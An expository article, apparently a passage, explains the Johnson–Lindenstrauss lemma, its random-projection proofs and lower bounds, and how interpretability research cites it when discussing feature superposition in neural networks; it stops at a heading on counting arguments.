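# The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma and random projection as a model of how neural networks store features

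## What does the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma say, and what has it to do with neural networks?

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma states that any finite set of points in a high-dimensional space can be mapped linearly into a space of far fewer dimensions while changing the distance between any two points by only a small percentage. The number of dimensions needed grows with the logarithm of the number of points, and a suitably scaled random matrix is, with high probability, such a map. Johnson and Lindenstrauss (1984) proved the lemma in *Extensions of Lipschitz Mappings into a Hilbert Space* as a step towards a different theorem. Computer scientists later used it for nearest-neighbour search, clustering and numerical linear algebra. More recently, interpretability researchers, who study what the internal states of a neural network represent, have often cited it in support of superposition,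 the idea that a network can store more properties of its input than it has dimensions.

### Vectors, distances and linear maps

A vector in D dimensions is a list of D numbers. For example, x = (3, 4, 0) and y = (0, 4, 3) are vectors in three dimensions. Their inner product ⟨x, y⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, 0 + 16 + 0 = 16. The length of a vector, ‖x‖, is the square root of its inner product with itself, which is 5 for both x and y. The Euclidean distance between x and y is the length of x − y = (3, 0, −3), which is √18, or about 4.24. The cosine of the angle between them is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths, 16/25 = 0.64.

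The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are orthogonal (at right angles). In a space of d dimensions, at most d directions can be mutually orthogonal. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors in a few specific large dimensions* (Luisto, 2025) calls two vectors ε-almost orthogonal if this cosine lies between −ε and ε. With ε = 0.1, the angle can be anywhere from about 84 to 96 degrees.

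A linear map f multiplies a vector by a fixed matrix, so f(x) − f(y) = f(x − y). The map that drops the third entry sends x to (3, 4) and y to (0, 4), which reduces their squared distance from 18 to 9. It also sends (0, 0, 1) to zero. Every linear map into fewer dimensions sends some nonzero vector to zero, so none can preserve all distances in the whole space. The lemma avoids this problem because it applies only to a finite list of points.

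### The lemma, for n points and for one

Freksen (2021), in *An Introduction to Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms*, states it for squared distances. Take any n points in D dimensions and any ε between 0 and 1. Then there is a map f into d dimensions, where d is a constant times ε⁻² log n, such that every pair of points x and y satisfies

(1 − ε) ‖x − y‖² ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖² ≤ (1 + ε) ‖x − y‖².

Other authors, including Matoušek in *On variants of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma*, bound the distance itself instead of its square, which changes only the constant. Matoušek adds that all known proofs construct f as a random linear map.

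The number ε is the distortion, the largest relative error the map may make in the squared distance between any two points. At ε = 0.1, a squared distance of 18 can come out anywhere from 16.2 to 19.8. Halving ε multiplies d by four, while going from a million points to a trillion only doubles it. The original dimension D does not appear in the bound. Any n points span at most n dimensions, so they can always be moved into n dimensions without error, whatever D is. For a fixed ε, the lemma reduces the number of dimensions needed from n to a multiple of log n. For a small set and a small ε there may be no reduction, since ε⁻² log n can easily be larger than n.

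Behind this statement stands a second one, the distributional version, about one random matrix and one vector. Choose a failure probability δ. There is a recipe for drawing a random linear map f into d dimensions, with d now a constant times ε⁻² log(1/δ), such that for any single vector x

| ‖f(x)‖² − ‖x‖² | ≤ ε ‖x‖² with probability at least 1 − δ.

This is a fixed-input guarantee, which means it holds for a vector x chosen before the matrix is drawn. No single matrix works for every x, because each one flattens some directions. For n points, we apply the guarantee to the n(n − 1)/2 differences x − y with δ = 1/n². The chance that the map fails on any of them is then below one half, so a good map exists, and a few draws will usually find one.

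As Freksen points out, the recipe uses D, n and ε but not the points, so one can draw the matrix before the data exist. Principal component analysis, the usual alternative, computes its map from the data and minimises the average error over them, but it does not bound the error for any particular pair of points.

The form of the lemma that is useful for neural networks concerns inner products. An inner product is a combination of squared lengths, 4⟨x, y⟩ = ‖x + y‖² − ‖x − y‖², so a linear map that nearly preserves the lengths of sums and differences also nearly preserves inner products. In Freksen's version, the error is at most ε‖x‖‖y‖. The D standard basis vectors, each with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, are orthogonal in D dimensions. The map sends them to D vectors in d dimensions with lengths close to 1 and pairwise inner products of at most ε in absolute value. Rearranging the formula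 for d gives D = exp(ε²d/C) for some constant C, so the number of nearly orthogonal directions can grow exponentially with the dimension d.

### Where it came from

Johnson and Lindenstrauss used the lemma to study how Lipschitz maps can be extended, not to compress data. A Lipschitz map never stretches a distance by more than a fixed factor. Their paper came from a 1982 conference at Yale on analysis and probability, whose proceedings appeared in 1984. It shows that a Lipschitz map from n points of a metric space into a Hilbert space (a Euclidean space that may have infinitely many dimensions) can be extended to the whole metric space with the stretching factor growing by a factor of at most a constant times √(log n), as Marcus and Pisier had conjectured. The lemma was their "main tool", and the random map in their proof was an orthogonal projection onto a random subspace. *A Simple Proof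 of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Extension Theorem* (2019) simplifies their argument and proves the theorem without any dimension reduction.

### Features and superposition

A neural network processes its input in layers, and its state at each layer is a list of d numbers called the activation vector. According to figures Luisto collected, d is 768 in the small version of the language model GPT-2 and 12,288 in the much larger GPT-3. Interpretability researchers want to describe this vector in terms of features, which are properties of the input that the network represents.

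"Feature" is hard to define precisely. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) define a feature as any function that assigns a number to each input text, such as whether it is a question or whether it is about dogs. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), mostly researchers at the AI company Anthropic, consider definitions this broad too permissive because they make "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". They prefer to count a property as a feature if a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to it, though they admit that this is slightly circular. For the mathematics, it is enough to model an input's features as a long vector z with m entries, one per feature and most of them zero.

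The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that the activation vector is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one per feature:

activation = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ = Az.

The vector aᵢ is the feature direction of feature i, and these directions are the columns of the matrix A. Each zᵢ may depend on the text in a complicated way, since only the step from features to activations has to be linear.

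Garg and colleagues distinguish linear representation from linear accessibility, which further requires that linear probes can read the features back. A linear probe for feature i is a fixed vector bᵢ whose inner product with the activation is within some readout error η of zᵢ. Elhage and colleagues had treated accessibility as a benefit of linear representation, because the next layer of a network begins with a linear function, so one of its neurons can pick out a direction. Garg and colleagues prove that accessibility is a stronger condition and can require more dimensions.

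Superposition means that m is larger than d: the network stores more features than it has dimensions. The feature directions then cannot all be orthogonal. Writing out what a probe returns shows the price:

⟨bᵢ, Az⟩ = zᵢ⟨bᵢ, aᵢ⟩ + the sum of zⱼ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩ over all other features j.

That last sum is the interference, the part of the readout for feature i that other active features cause.

Suppose a network stores three features in a plane, using directions of length 1 that are 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has inner product −½. The readout for each feature is the inner product of the activation vector with that feature's direction. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, the readouts are 1, −½ and −½. The network can remove the two negative readouts with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If the first two features are both active with value 1, the readouts are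 ½, ½ and −1, so both true values come out at half their size. If all three are active with value 1, the directions cancel and the activation vector is zero, the same as for an input with no features. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, which means that few features are active at the same time.

The hypothesis grew out of the observation that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One would expect this if a network had more features than neurons.

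### How *Toy Models of Superposition* uses the lemma

After introducing the superposition hypothesis, *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues) lists two mathematical results which "suggest that something like this might be plausible". The first, a bullet point headed "Almost Orthogonal Vectors", cites the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma and states that a d-dimensional space holds only d orthogonal vectors but exp(d) vectors whose pairwise cosines stay below ε. The second is compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a sparse vector from a lower-dimensional projection of it. Based on these results, the paper proposes that features lie along almost orthogonal directions, and that networks tolerate the interference because sparse features are seldom active at the same time.

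This is a fair motivation, not presented as a proof, but the shorthand exp(d) leaves out the factor ε², which matters a great deal at realistic widths. The full exponent is ε²d/C. With ε = 0.1 and C = 4, a value that already suffices for random vectors of plus and minus ones, the formula guarantees about 20 trillion nearly orthogonal vectors for d = 12,288 but only about seven for d = 768. Many more than seven fit, since a 768-dimensional space has room for 768 exactly orthogonal vectors. This supports Luisto's warning that results of this type tend to give poor estimates below several thousand dimensions.

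Elhage and colleagues also qualify the exponential count later in their paper. The count assumes that the number of active features, k, stays small as the total number of features, m, grows. In their toy networks, each feature is active with a fixed probability p, so k grows with m. A lower bound from compressed sensing then requires the width, d, to be at least of order m·p·log(1/p), so the number of features can grow only in proportion to the width. If each feature is active one time in a thousand, the limit is about 145 features per dimension, up to a constant factor that the bound does not specify.

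### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who cite the lemma in support of superposition tend to conflate three claims: that many nearly orthogonal directions exist in d dimensions, that a random map produces them, and that a trained network uses them.

The existence of the directions is a fact of geometry that one can prove without randomness or this lemma. Mathematicians study the same question in the problem of spherical codes, which is how many points one can spread over a sphere while keeping them well apart. *Binary encoding as a simple explicit construction*, a LessWrong forum post, notes that people sometimes explain superposition by the lemma, calls the lemma counterintuitive, and starts instead from the 2ᵈ strings of d plus and minus ones. If every pair has to be nearly orthogonal, one can use only some of these strings, because two strings that differ in one place have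 cosine 1 − 2/d.

The lemma adds that a random map produces such directions, so nobody has to search for a good arrangement or know which features will matter. This makes random projection attractive as a model of a network. If we set D = m and let A be a random d × m matrix, we can calculate how large the interference will be.

Whether a trained network uses nearly orthogonal directions is an empirical question on which the lemma has no bearing. The lemma concerns a matrix drawn without looking at the data, whereas training adjusts A to the data step by step. When Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to store five sparse features in two dimensions, the directions settled into a regular pentagon, which random drawing would be very unlikely to produce. They thought it "very unclear" what carries over from such models to real networks. More than three years later, Garg and colleagues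 still described the lemma and compressed sensing as only "suggestive" here.

Good readout does not require feature directions to be nearly orthogonal, either. Garg and colleagues give an example with two features in a plane, "cat" along (½, √3/2) and "happy" along (1, 0), only 60 degrees apart. The probes (0, 2/√3) and (1, −1/√3) recover "cat" and "happy" respectively without error, because each probe is orthogonal to the other feature's direction. They show that strongly correlated feature directions can also occur in superposition, provided that each probe is nearly orthogonal to the directions of the other features. So even a network with excellent linear readout could have feature directions that look nothing like the columns of a random matrix.

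Measurements on real models are hard to interpret for a related reason. Luisto computed the cosines between the input embeddings of several language models, the vectors that stand for single words or word fragments, and found that most were positive instead of centred on zero. This doesn't necessarily count against the random picture because, as Luisto notes, an embedding may well be a mixture of many underlying directions, and two mixtures that share some directions will have a positive cosine even if the directions themselves are orthogonal.

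## Why does a random projection preserve distances?

Each coordinate of a randomly projected vector gives an independent, noisy estimate of the original vector's length, and the average of many such estimates is usually close to the true length. The chance of a noticeable error falls exponentially as the target dimension d grows, so a few thousand dimensions can be enough to avoid such errors across billions of pairs of points at once. The proof below uses a matrix R with d rows and D columns, whose entries are drawn independently from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d. *Improving the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma* (2010) sketches this proof, and Cui (2026) gives it in full in the textbook *The Statistical Compass*.

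### Why not just drop coordinates?

The simplest way to reduce D dimensions to d is to keep only d of the coordinates. As Achlioptas points out in *Database-friendly Random Projections*, this fails for two points that are far apart but differ in only one coordinate, because we will probably discard that coordinate. This method would work if every coordinate contributed about equally to every distance.

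A random rotation spreads a vector's length roughly evenly across its coordinates. Take the vector (1, 0, …, 0) in 10,000 dimensions. After a random rotation it still has length 1, but its entries are typically about 0.01 in size, and the first 1,000 account for about a tenth of the squared length. Keeping the first d of the D coordinates and multiplying by √(D/d) therefore roughly restores the original length. Johnson and Lindenstrauss used this map.

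A Gaussian matrix does nearly the same thing with less computation. Its rows point in uniformly random directions but aren't required to be orthogonal or equal in length. Achlioptas notes that little is lost, since in high dimensions the rows are nearly orthogonal and nearly equal in length anyway. Multiplying by such a matrix is not strictly a projection, though the literature calls it one.

### The squared length of one projected vector

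Let u be any fixed vector of length 1. The i-th entry of Ru is

Rᵢ₁u₁ + Rᵢ₂u₂ + … + R_{iD}u_D.

A weighted sum of independent Gaussians is again Gaussian, and its variance is the sum of the squared weights times 1/d. The squared weights sum to ‖u‖² = 1, so each entry of Ru has mean 0 and variance 1/d, whatever direction u points in. Different entries use different rows of R, so they are independent. Hence

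d‖Ru‖² = g₁² + g₂² + … + g_d²,

where the gᵢ are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. A sum of this kind has the chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom, whose mean is d and whose variance is 2d. Dividing by d, we find that ‖Ru‖² has mean 1 and standard deviation √(2/d). For d = 10,000 the standard deviation is about 0.014, so a 10 percent error in the squared length is a deviation of seven standard deviations. The original dimension D has already dropped out.

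To bound the probability of such a deviation, write Z = d‖Ru‖² and pick a number t between 0 and ½. Markov's inequality states that a nonnegative random quantity exceeds a level a with probability at most its mean divided by a. Applied to exp(tZ), it gives

P(Z ≥ (1 + ε)d) ≤ exp(−t(1 + ε)d) · E[exp(tZ)].

For a single standard Gaussian g, the mean of exp(tg²) is 1/√(1 − 2t). The d squares are independent, so the mean of exp(tZ) is this number to the power d, and the right-hand side becomes

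[exp(−t(1 + ε)) / √(1 − 2t)]ᵈ.

The inequality holds for every allowed t, so we may choose the best one. Setting the derivative to zero gives t = ε/(2(1 + ε)), and the bound is then exp(−(d/2)(ε − ln(1 + ε))). Since ln(1 + ε) is at most ε − ε²/2 + ε³/3, we arrive at

P(‖Ru‖² ≥ 1 + ε) ≤ exp(−(d/2)(ε²/2 − ε³/3)).

The same steps with −t in place of t show that ‖Ru‖² falls below 1 − ε with probability at most exp(−dε²/4), which is smaller still. Altogether, the squared length of u changes by more than a fraction ε with probability at most

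2 exp(−(d/2)(ε²/2 − ε³/3)).

### From one vector to all pairs

Now take n distinct points. For each pair x and y, let u be the normalised difference (x − y)/‖x − y‖. Because R is linear,

‖Rx − Ry‖² / ‖x − y‖² = ‖Ru‖²,

so R preserves the squared distance between x and y to within ε exactly when it preserves the squared length of u to within ε. There are n(n − 1)/2 such vectors u.

The union bound says that the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. It holds however the events depend on one another. This matters here because all pairs share the same matrix and many share a point. The probability that R distorts any pair by more than ε is therefore at most

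n(n − 1) · exp(−(d/2)(ε²/2 − ε³/3)).

If d ≥ 4 ln n / (ε²/2 − ε³/3), the exponential is at most 1/n² and the whole expression is at most 1 − 1/n. R therefore preserves every pairwise distance with positive probability, so a suitable matrix exists, which proves the lemma.

The required dimension d grows only logarithmically with n because the number of pairs grows like n², while the failure probability of each pair shrinks exponentially in d. To keep the product of these two quantities below 1, d only has to grow like the logarithm of n². Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance, gives a weaker bound of 2/(dε²) on the failure probability of one pair. The union bound would then require about n²/ε² dimensions, or a trillion for 100,000 points at ε = 0.1.

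### How many dimensions is that?

Dasgupta and Gupta (2003) obtained the same explicit condition for a random subspace in *An Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Johnson and Lindenstrauss*. They projected a random unit vector onto its first d coordinates, which gives the same distribution of lengths as projecting a fixed unit vector onto a random subspace. Normalising a list of Gaussians gives a random unit vector.

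For n = 100,000 points, 4 ln n is about 46.05. At ε = 0.1, the denominator is 0.005 − 0.00033 = 0.00467, and the condition requires about 9,900 dimensions. At ε = 0.5, the denominator is 0.0833, and about 553 dimensions are enough. Each tenfold increase in the number of points adds about 2,000 dimensions at ε = 0.1 and about 110 at ε = 0.5.

For small ε, the condition is close to d = 8 ln n / ε². According to *Optimal Bounds for Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transformations*, about 4 ln(1/δ)/ε² dimensions suffice, to leading order, for one vector with failure probability δ. Covering all pairs means setting δ to about 1/n², so ln(1/δ) is about 2 ln n and the 4 becomes an 8. This calculation doesn't settle whether some other map needs fewer dimensions.

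At this d, the proof guarantees success with probability only 1/n, so Dasgupta and Gupta suggest repeating the draw a number of times proportional to n. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, replace the 4 by 2(2 + τ), which raises the success probability to at least 1 − 1/n^τ. For 100,000 points at ε = 0.1, guaranteeing a 99 percent chance of success this way takes about 11,800 dimensions. Cui's simpler formula, (8/ε²) ln(n(n − 1)/δ), gives about 22,100 for the same guarantee because it uses a simpler but weaker exponent. The matrix behaves the same whichever formula one uses. If we replace the exponential bound with an accurate approximation to the chi-square tail, the expected number of badly distorted pairs at d = 9,900 is only about 0.03, so a single draw would almost always succeed.

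Suppose a network's activation vectors have 4,096 entries and we model them as random projections of 100,000 fixed points. This width is less than half of what ε = 0.1 requires. The smallest ε it satisfies is 0.16, which allows an error of about 8 percent in the distance itself. For a billion points, ε rises only to 0.22. The lemma therefore applies at a width of a few thousand and depends little on the number of points, but it guarantees only moderate accuracy. Reaching ε = 0.01 for 100,000 points would require almost a million dimensions, more than enough to give each point its own.

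### Inner products

The bound for inner products, which matter because linear probes compute them, follows from their expression as a combination of squared lengths. For two vectors x and y of length 1, linearity gives

4⟨Rx, Ry⟩ = ‖R(x + y)‖² − ‖R(x − y)‖².

Suppose R preserves the squared lengths of x + y and x − y to within a fraction ε. In the worst case, one error is positive and the other negative, and they add up to ε(‖x + y‖² + ‖x − y‖²). The sum in brackets is 2‖x‖² + 2‖y‖² = 4. Dividing by 4, we find that the inner product changes by at most ε. For vectors of any length, we apply this to x/‖x‖ and y/‖y‖ and scale back up:

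| ⟨Rx, Ry⟩ − ⟨x, y⟩ | ≤ ε‖x‖‖y‖.

R must therefore preserve the lengths of the sums and differences of the normalised points, x/‖x‖ + y/‖y‖ and x/‖x‖ − y/‖y‖. Preserving the distances between the points covers only the differences. Freksen covers the sums by adding the negative of every point to the set, because the distance from x to −y is the length of x + y. Normalising also gives a tighter bound when the points have different lengths. If R preserves only the lengths of x + y and x − y, the argument bounds the error by ε(‖x‖² + ‖y‖²)/2, which for lengths 1 and 10 is 50.5ε instead of 10ε.

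These requirements double the number of fixed vectors to n(n − 1). By the union bound, only about 300 extra dimensions are enough for a random matrix to satisfy them at ε = 0.1.

A random projection is guaranteed to change a squared distance by only a small percentage, so a small distance stays small. For inner products, the guarantee allows an additive error, whose size depends on the lengths of the vectors and not on the inner product. If two unit vectors have inner product 0.02 and ε = 0.1, the projected value can lie anywhere between −0.08 and 0.12, so even the sign may be wrong.

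This effect is not an artefact of the worst-case bound. For unit vectors, ⟨Rx, Ry⟩ has the correct mean, ⟨x, y⟩, but its variance is (1 + ⟨x, y⟩²)/d, so its standard deviation is at least 1/√d, even if x and y are orthogonal. With d = 4,096 this is about 0.016, nearly as large as the inner product of 0.02 in the example.

### Typical and largest cosines

With D = m, R maps the m standard basis vectors e₁, …, eₘ to its columns, which serve as the feature directions a₁, …, aₘ in the model of a network. The m² vectors to preserve are all eᵢ + eⱼ and eᵢ − eⱼ, and the eᵢ themselves so that each column has length close to 1. For m = 100,000 and ε = 0.1, about 10,200 dimensions are enough for the union bound. The columns then have inner products of at most 0.1 in absolute value and cosines of at most 0.1/0.9, or 0.11.

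The argument through lengths gives a loose bound, because it allows for the two errors adding up in the worst way for every pair. Working with the columns directly gives a sharper one. If we fix aᵢ and rescale it to length 1, its inner product with the independent column aⱼ is again a weighted sum of Gaussians, with mean 0 and variance 1/d. Since aⱼ has length close to 1, this inner product is nearly the cosine of the angle between the two columns, so a typical cosine is about 1/√d in size. At d = 4,096 it is 0.016, which corresponds to an angle within one degree of a right angle.

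The largest cosine is another matter. A set of 100,000 columns has about five billion pairs, and among so many there will be some unusually bad ones. The probability that a given pair has a cosine above t in absolute value is at most 2 exp(−dt²/2). Multiplying by the m²/2 pairs, we expect at most m² exp(−dt²/2) pairs above t. This number falls to 1 at

t = √(4 ln m / d).

So the coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between two different feature directions, is unlikely to be much larger than √(4 ln m / d). For large m, it is usually slightly smaller. At d = 4,096 and m = 100,000, the formula gives 0.106, almost seven times the typical cosine. Solving for m gives m = exp(μ²d/4), the exponential count with C = 4. For 100,000 directions, the formula falls to 0.1 at about 4,600 dimensions, less than half as many as the argument through lengths required.

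The table compares three widths, each with 100,000 points or directions. Two of them match real models, 768 for GPT-2 small and 12,288 for GPT-3.

| Width d | Distance error ε from the explicit bound | Typical cosine, 1/√d | Largest cosine, √(4 ln m / d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.41 | 0.036 | 0.24 |
| 4,096 | 0.16 | 0.016 | 0.11 |
| 12,288 | 0.09 | 0.009 | 0.06 |

The typical cosine does not depend on m, so adding directions does not make an average pair any less orthogonal. The largest cosine does grow, but only as the square root of log m. At d = 4,096, going from 100,000 directions to a billion raises it from 0.11 to 0.14.

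Very few pairs of directions have a cosine near the maximum in absolute value. Among 100,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, each has a cosine beyond ±0.05 with roughly 140 of the others, or about one in 700. When a single feature is active, the coherence (the largest absolute cosine between any two directions) bounds the false signal it can cause in any other feature's readout. When several features are active, their false signals add up, so the typical size of the cosines matters as well as the maximum.

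### Why random signs work as well

The proof used the fact that weighted sums of Gaussians are again Gaussian. This makes the calculation easy, but the result also holds without it, for example when each entry of the matrix is +1/√d or −1/√d, chosen by a fair coin toss. Freksen credits this construction to Arriaga and Vempala, and notes that later authors often credited only Achlioptas, who developed it independently and published it two years later.

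Achlioptas proved that the explicit bound also holds for random signs. His argument compares moments, the averages of powers of a random quantity. Let q = s₁u₁ + … + s_Du_D, where the sⱼ are independent random signs and u has length 1. When we multiply out an even power of q, every term that contains an odd power of some sign averages to zero. The remaining terms contain only even powers, so none is negative. An even power of a sign is always 1, and the same power of a standard Gaussian averages at least 1. Every even moment of q is therefore at most the corresponding Gaussian moment.

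The mean of exp(tq²) is a sum of these even moments with positive coefficients, so it is at most 1/√(1 − 2t), and the same bound on the upper tail holds. For the lower tail, a bound on the fourth moment is enough.

The worst case for random signs is a vector whose entries are all equal in size. In two dimensions, take u = (1/√2, 1/√2). A row of random signs is parallel to u half the time and orthogonal to it otherwise. In many dimensions, the inner product of such a vector with a row of signs is a sum of many small independent terms, so it is close to Gaussian by the central limit theorem. Random signs therefore preserve the length of even the worst vector about as well as a Gaussian matrix preserves the length of any vector.

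The standard basis vectors are the other extreme, and random signs do better than Gaussians for them. Each column has d entries of size 1/√d, so its length is exactly 1. The cosine between two columns is an average of d independent signs, so Hoeffding's inequality, a standard tail bound for sums of bounded random terms, gives the same bound of 2 exp(−dt²/2) used above.

The entries need a mean of zero, equal variance and tails that fall off at least as fast as a Gaussian's. Freksen lists several papers that prove the lemma under these conditions. Achlioptas showed that one can even set two thirds of the entries to zero at random, if the others are scaled up to compensate.

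### What "oblivious to the data" means

The matrix of a random projection does not depend on the data, so we can draw it before the data exist. Bandeira and colleagues note that this helps when points arrive one at a time, because we can project each point as it arrives and need to know only roughly the logarithm of how many will come.

The guarantee holds only if the choice of points does not depend on R. Someone who has seen R can pick two distinct points whose difference R sends to zero, so that both have the same projection.

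An oblivious map cannot adapt to structure in the data. If 100,000 points lie in a ten-dimensional subspace, principal component analysis can reduce them to ten dimensions without error. A random projection to ten dimensions distorts the distances badly, and some distortion remains even with more dimensions. Random projection does benefit somewhat from the structure. Bandeira and colleagues show that, for a fixed subspace of dimension r, a constant times (r + log(1/δ))/ε² dimensions are enough to preserve the lengths of all vectors in it, however many points there are, though this number still grows as 1/ε² as the allowed distortion ε shrinks.

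In the random-projection model of a network, the cosine between two feature directions therefore does not depend on how the features behave. Two features that often occur together, and so often interfere, are as likely to have a large cosine as two that never occur together.

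## Can any embedding use fewer dimensions?

In the worst case, no map can use far fewer dimensions than a random projection. Unless ε is very small, some sets of n points need at least a constant times ε⁻² log n dimensions under any map with distortion ε, even a nonlinear one chosen to suit the points. When ε is very small, a map chosen to suit the points can use somewhat fewer dimensions than a random one. Orthogonal points, which represent single features in the model of a network, are an easier case, and error-correcting codes can pack their images into d dimensions better than random drawing does.

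### What a lower bound claims

The lemma guarantees a suitable map for every set of n points. A lower bound means that for at least one set, every map with distortion ε needs at least a certain number of dimensions. Other sets may need far fewer. For example, n points on a line fit into one dimension without error. A lower bound also cannot exceed D or n − 1, since n points always fit into n − 1 dimensions without error if one of them is the origin.

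Johnson and Lindenstrauss already knew that the number of dimensions must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of n. A comparison of volumes shows why. Suppose n points are all at distance 1 from each other, and a map into d dimensions keeps these distances between 1 and 1.5. The balls of radius ½ around the images do not overlap, and all of them lie inside a ball of radius 2 around any one image. The large ball has 4ᵈ times the volume of a small one, so n is at most 4ᵈ and d is at least log₄ n. For a million points, this lower bound is only 10 dimensions. It is harder to show that the factor ε⁻² is also necessary.

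### Other random matrices

The distributional version of the lemma uses a constant times ε⁻² log(1/δ) dimensions. Up to a constant factor, no distribution over linear maps can give the same fixed-input guarantee with fewer, unless D is smaller, since D dimensions are always enough. Freksen credits this lower bound to Kane, Meka and Nelson (2011) and, independently, to Jayram and Woodruff (2013).

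To see why, suppose a distribution gives the guarantee for every fixed vector. The guarantee then holds for a vector drawn at random from the unit sphere, so at least one matrix in the distribution preserves the lengths of all but a fraction δ of the sphere. But a matrix with d rows depends on only d of the D directions, and the share of a random vector's squared length that lies in those directions varies. If D is much larger than d, the chance of a relative error above ε is at least about exp(−Cdε²) for some constant C. That chance is below δ only if d is at least a constant times ε⁻² log(1/δ). Later work showed that for small ε and δ, about 4 ln(1/δ)/ε² dimensions are both necessary and sufficient.

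This rules out a better matrix for the proof that treats each pair separately and adds up the failure probabilities, but it doesn't show that the lemma itself is optimal. Larsen and Nelson (2014) point out in *The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma is optimal for linear dimensionality reduction* that someone who knows the n points might find a map that suits those points without using randomness.

### Alon's rank argument

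A short argument about the rank of a matrix (the number of dimensions its columns span) shows that no map can use far fewer dimensions than the lemma does. *Perturbed identity matrices have high rank* gives a clean version of the proof, which Alon first published in 2003.

Suppose a map f embeds the origin and the n standard basis vectors e₁, …, eₙ in d dimensions with distortion ε, and sends the origin to itself. The images f(eᵢ) then have lengths close to 1 and pairwise inner products of at most 2ε in absolute value. We rescale the images to length exactly 1, which changes the inner products only slightly, and let B be the n × n matrix of these inner products. B has ones on the diagonal, and to keep the formulas simple, we now write ε for the largest absolute value of its other entries. The rank of B is at most d, because the images have d coordinates.

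The eigenvalues of B add up to the sum of its diagonal, which is n, and at most d of them are nonzero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, d numbers with sum n have squares that add up to at least n²/d. But the squared eigenvalues also add up to the sum of all squared entries of B, which is at most n + n(n − 1)ε². Hence

d ≥ n / (1 + (n − 1)ε²).

If ε is at most 1/√n, this gives d > n/2, so little reduction is possible. For larger ε, the bound levels off near 1/ε² as n grows. At ε = 0.1, the bound never exceeds 100 dimensions, however many vectors there are.

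The same calculation gives a lower limit on the typical cosine. Since the squared entries of B add up to at least n²/d, the average squared cosine between two different directions is at least (n/d − 1)/(n − 1), or about 1/d when n is much larger than d. For 100,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions, the root-mean-square cosine is at least 0.0153, compared with 0.0156 for random directions. No arrangement can make this noticeably smaller than random directions do, so any improvement has to come from reducing the largest cosines.

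To bring in log n, Alon raises every entry of B to a power q. The ones on the diagonal stay the same, while the other entries shrink to at most εᵠ. The rank grows, but only to a limited extent. Each entry of B is an inner product of two vectors with d coordinates. For d = 2 and q = 2, for example, multiplying out gives

(x₁y₁ + x₂y₂)² = x₁²y₁² + 2x₁x₂y₁y₂ + x₂²y₂²,

which is an inner product of vectors with three coordinates, so the new matrix has rank at most 3. In general, the rank is at most the number of ways to choose q of the d coordinates with repetition, which is the binomial coefficient C(d + q − 1, q).

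We choose q so that εᵠ = 1/√n. The new matrix then has rank at least n/2 by the first inequality, so C(d + q − 1, q) must be at least n/2. For a million vectors and ε = 0.1, q is 3 and the condition becomes d(d + 1)(d + 2)/6 ≥ 500,000, which requires at least 144 dimensions.

For general n and ε, the binomial coefficient is at most (e(d + q)/q)ᵠ. Taking q-th roots and using n^(1/q) = 1/ε², we find that d is at least roughly q/(eε²). Since q = ln n/(2 ln(1/ε)), this gives, for some constant c,

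d ≥ c · log n / (ε² log(1/ε)).

This lower bound is smaller than the lemma's dimension by a factor of log(1/ε). In the example, the bound is 144 dimensions, while a million random directions need roughly 5,500 to keep their largest cosine to 0.1. The gap comes mostly from the constants. Alon's theorem does not require B to be symmetric, so it also applies to inner products between feature directions and a separate list of probes.

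### A set that defeats every linear map

The missing factor of log(1/ε) could have meant that Alon's bound was too weak or that better maps exist. Larsen and Nelson describe evidence for each possibility. The highest known lower bound came from orthogonal points, and for them better maps do exist when ε is small. But random linear maps were the only known construction for arbitrary points, and those could not be improved.

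Larsen and Nelson resolved the question for linear maps by finding a harder set. It consists of the D standard basis vectors and D³ vectors whose entries are independent standard Gaussians. They showed that, for a suitable draw of the Gaussian vectors, every linear map that preserves the lengths of all these vectors to within ε needs at least a constant times min{D, ε⁻² log D} dimensions. The set has n = D³ + D points, so log n is about three times log D, and the bound matches the lemma up to a constant.

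Let A be a d × D matrix that preserves the lengths. The proof compares the sum of the eigenvalues of AᵀA with the sum of their squares, V. Because A preserves the lengths of the basis vectors, each of its columns has squared length close to 1, so the eigenvalues add up to about D. For a Gaussian vector g, the squared length of Ag has a mean of about D and a standard deviation of √(2V). Among D³ such vectors, at least one will deviate from the mean by a constant times √(V log D).

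But the squared length of g itself differs from D by at most a constant times √(D log D), and A may change it by only about εD. The deviation is therefore at most a constant times (εD + √(D log D)), and so V is at most a constant times (ε²D²/log D + D). Since AᵀA has rank at most d, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives d ≥ (sum of eigenvalues)²/V, which is at least a constant times min{D, ε⁻² log D}.

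So far we have shown that one matrix A fails on the Gaussian vectors, but a lower bound needs a single set of vectors on which every matrix fails. Larsen and Nelson approximate all possible matrices by a finite list of about exp(D² log D), ignoring constants. The chance that a given matrix on the list fails on none of the D³ Gaussian vectors is at most about exp(−D^2.75). By the union bound, this is small enough that some single set of vectors makes every matrix on the list fail. The argument reverses the proof of the lemma, which fixes the points and chooses the matrix at random.

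An algorithm that reads its data twice could examine the points on the first pass and choose a linear map to suit them before the second. Larsen and Nelson's bound implies that, in the worst case, this reduces the dimension by at most a constant factor.

### A counting argument for every map

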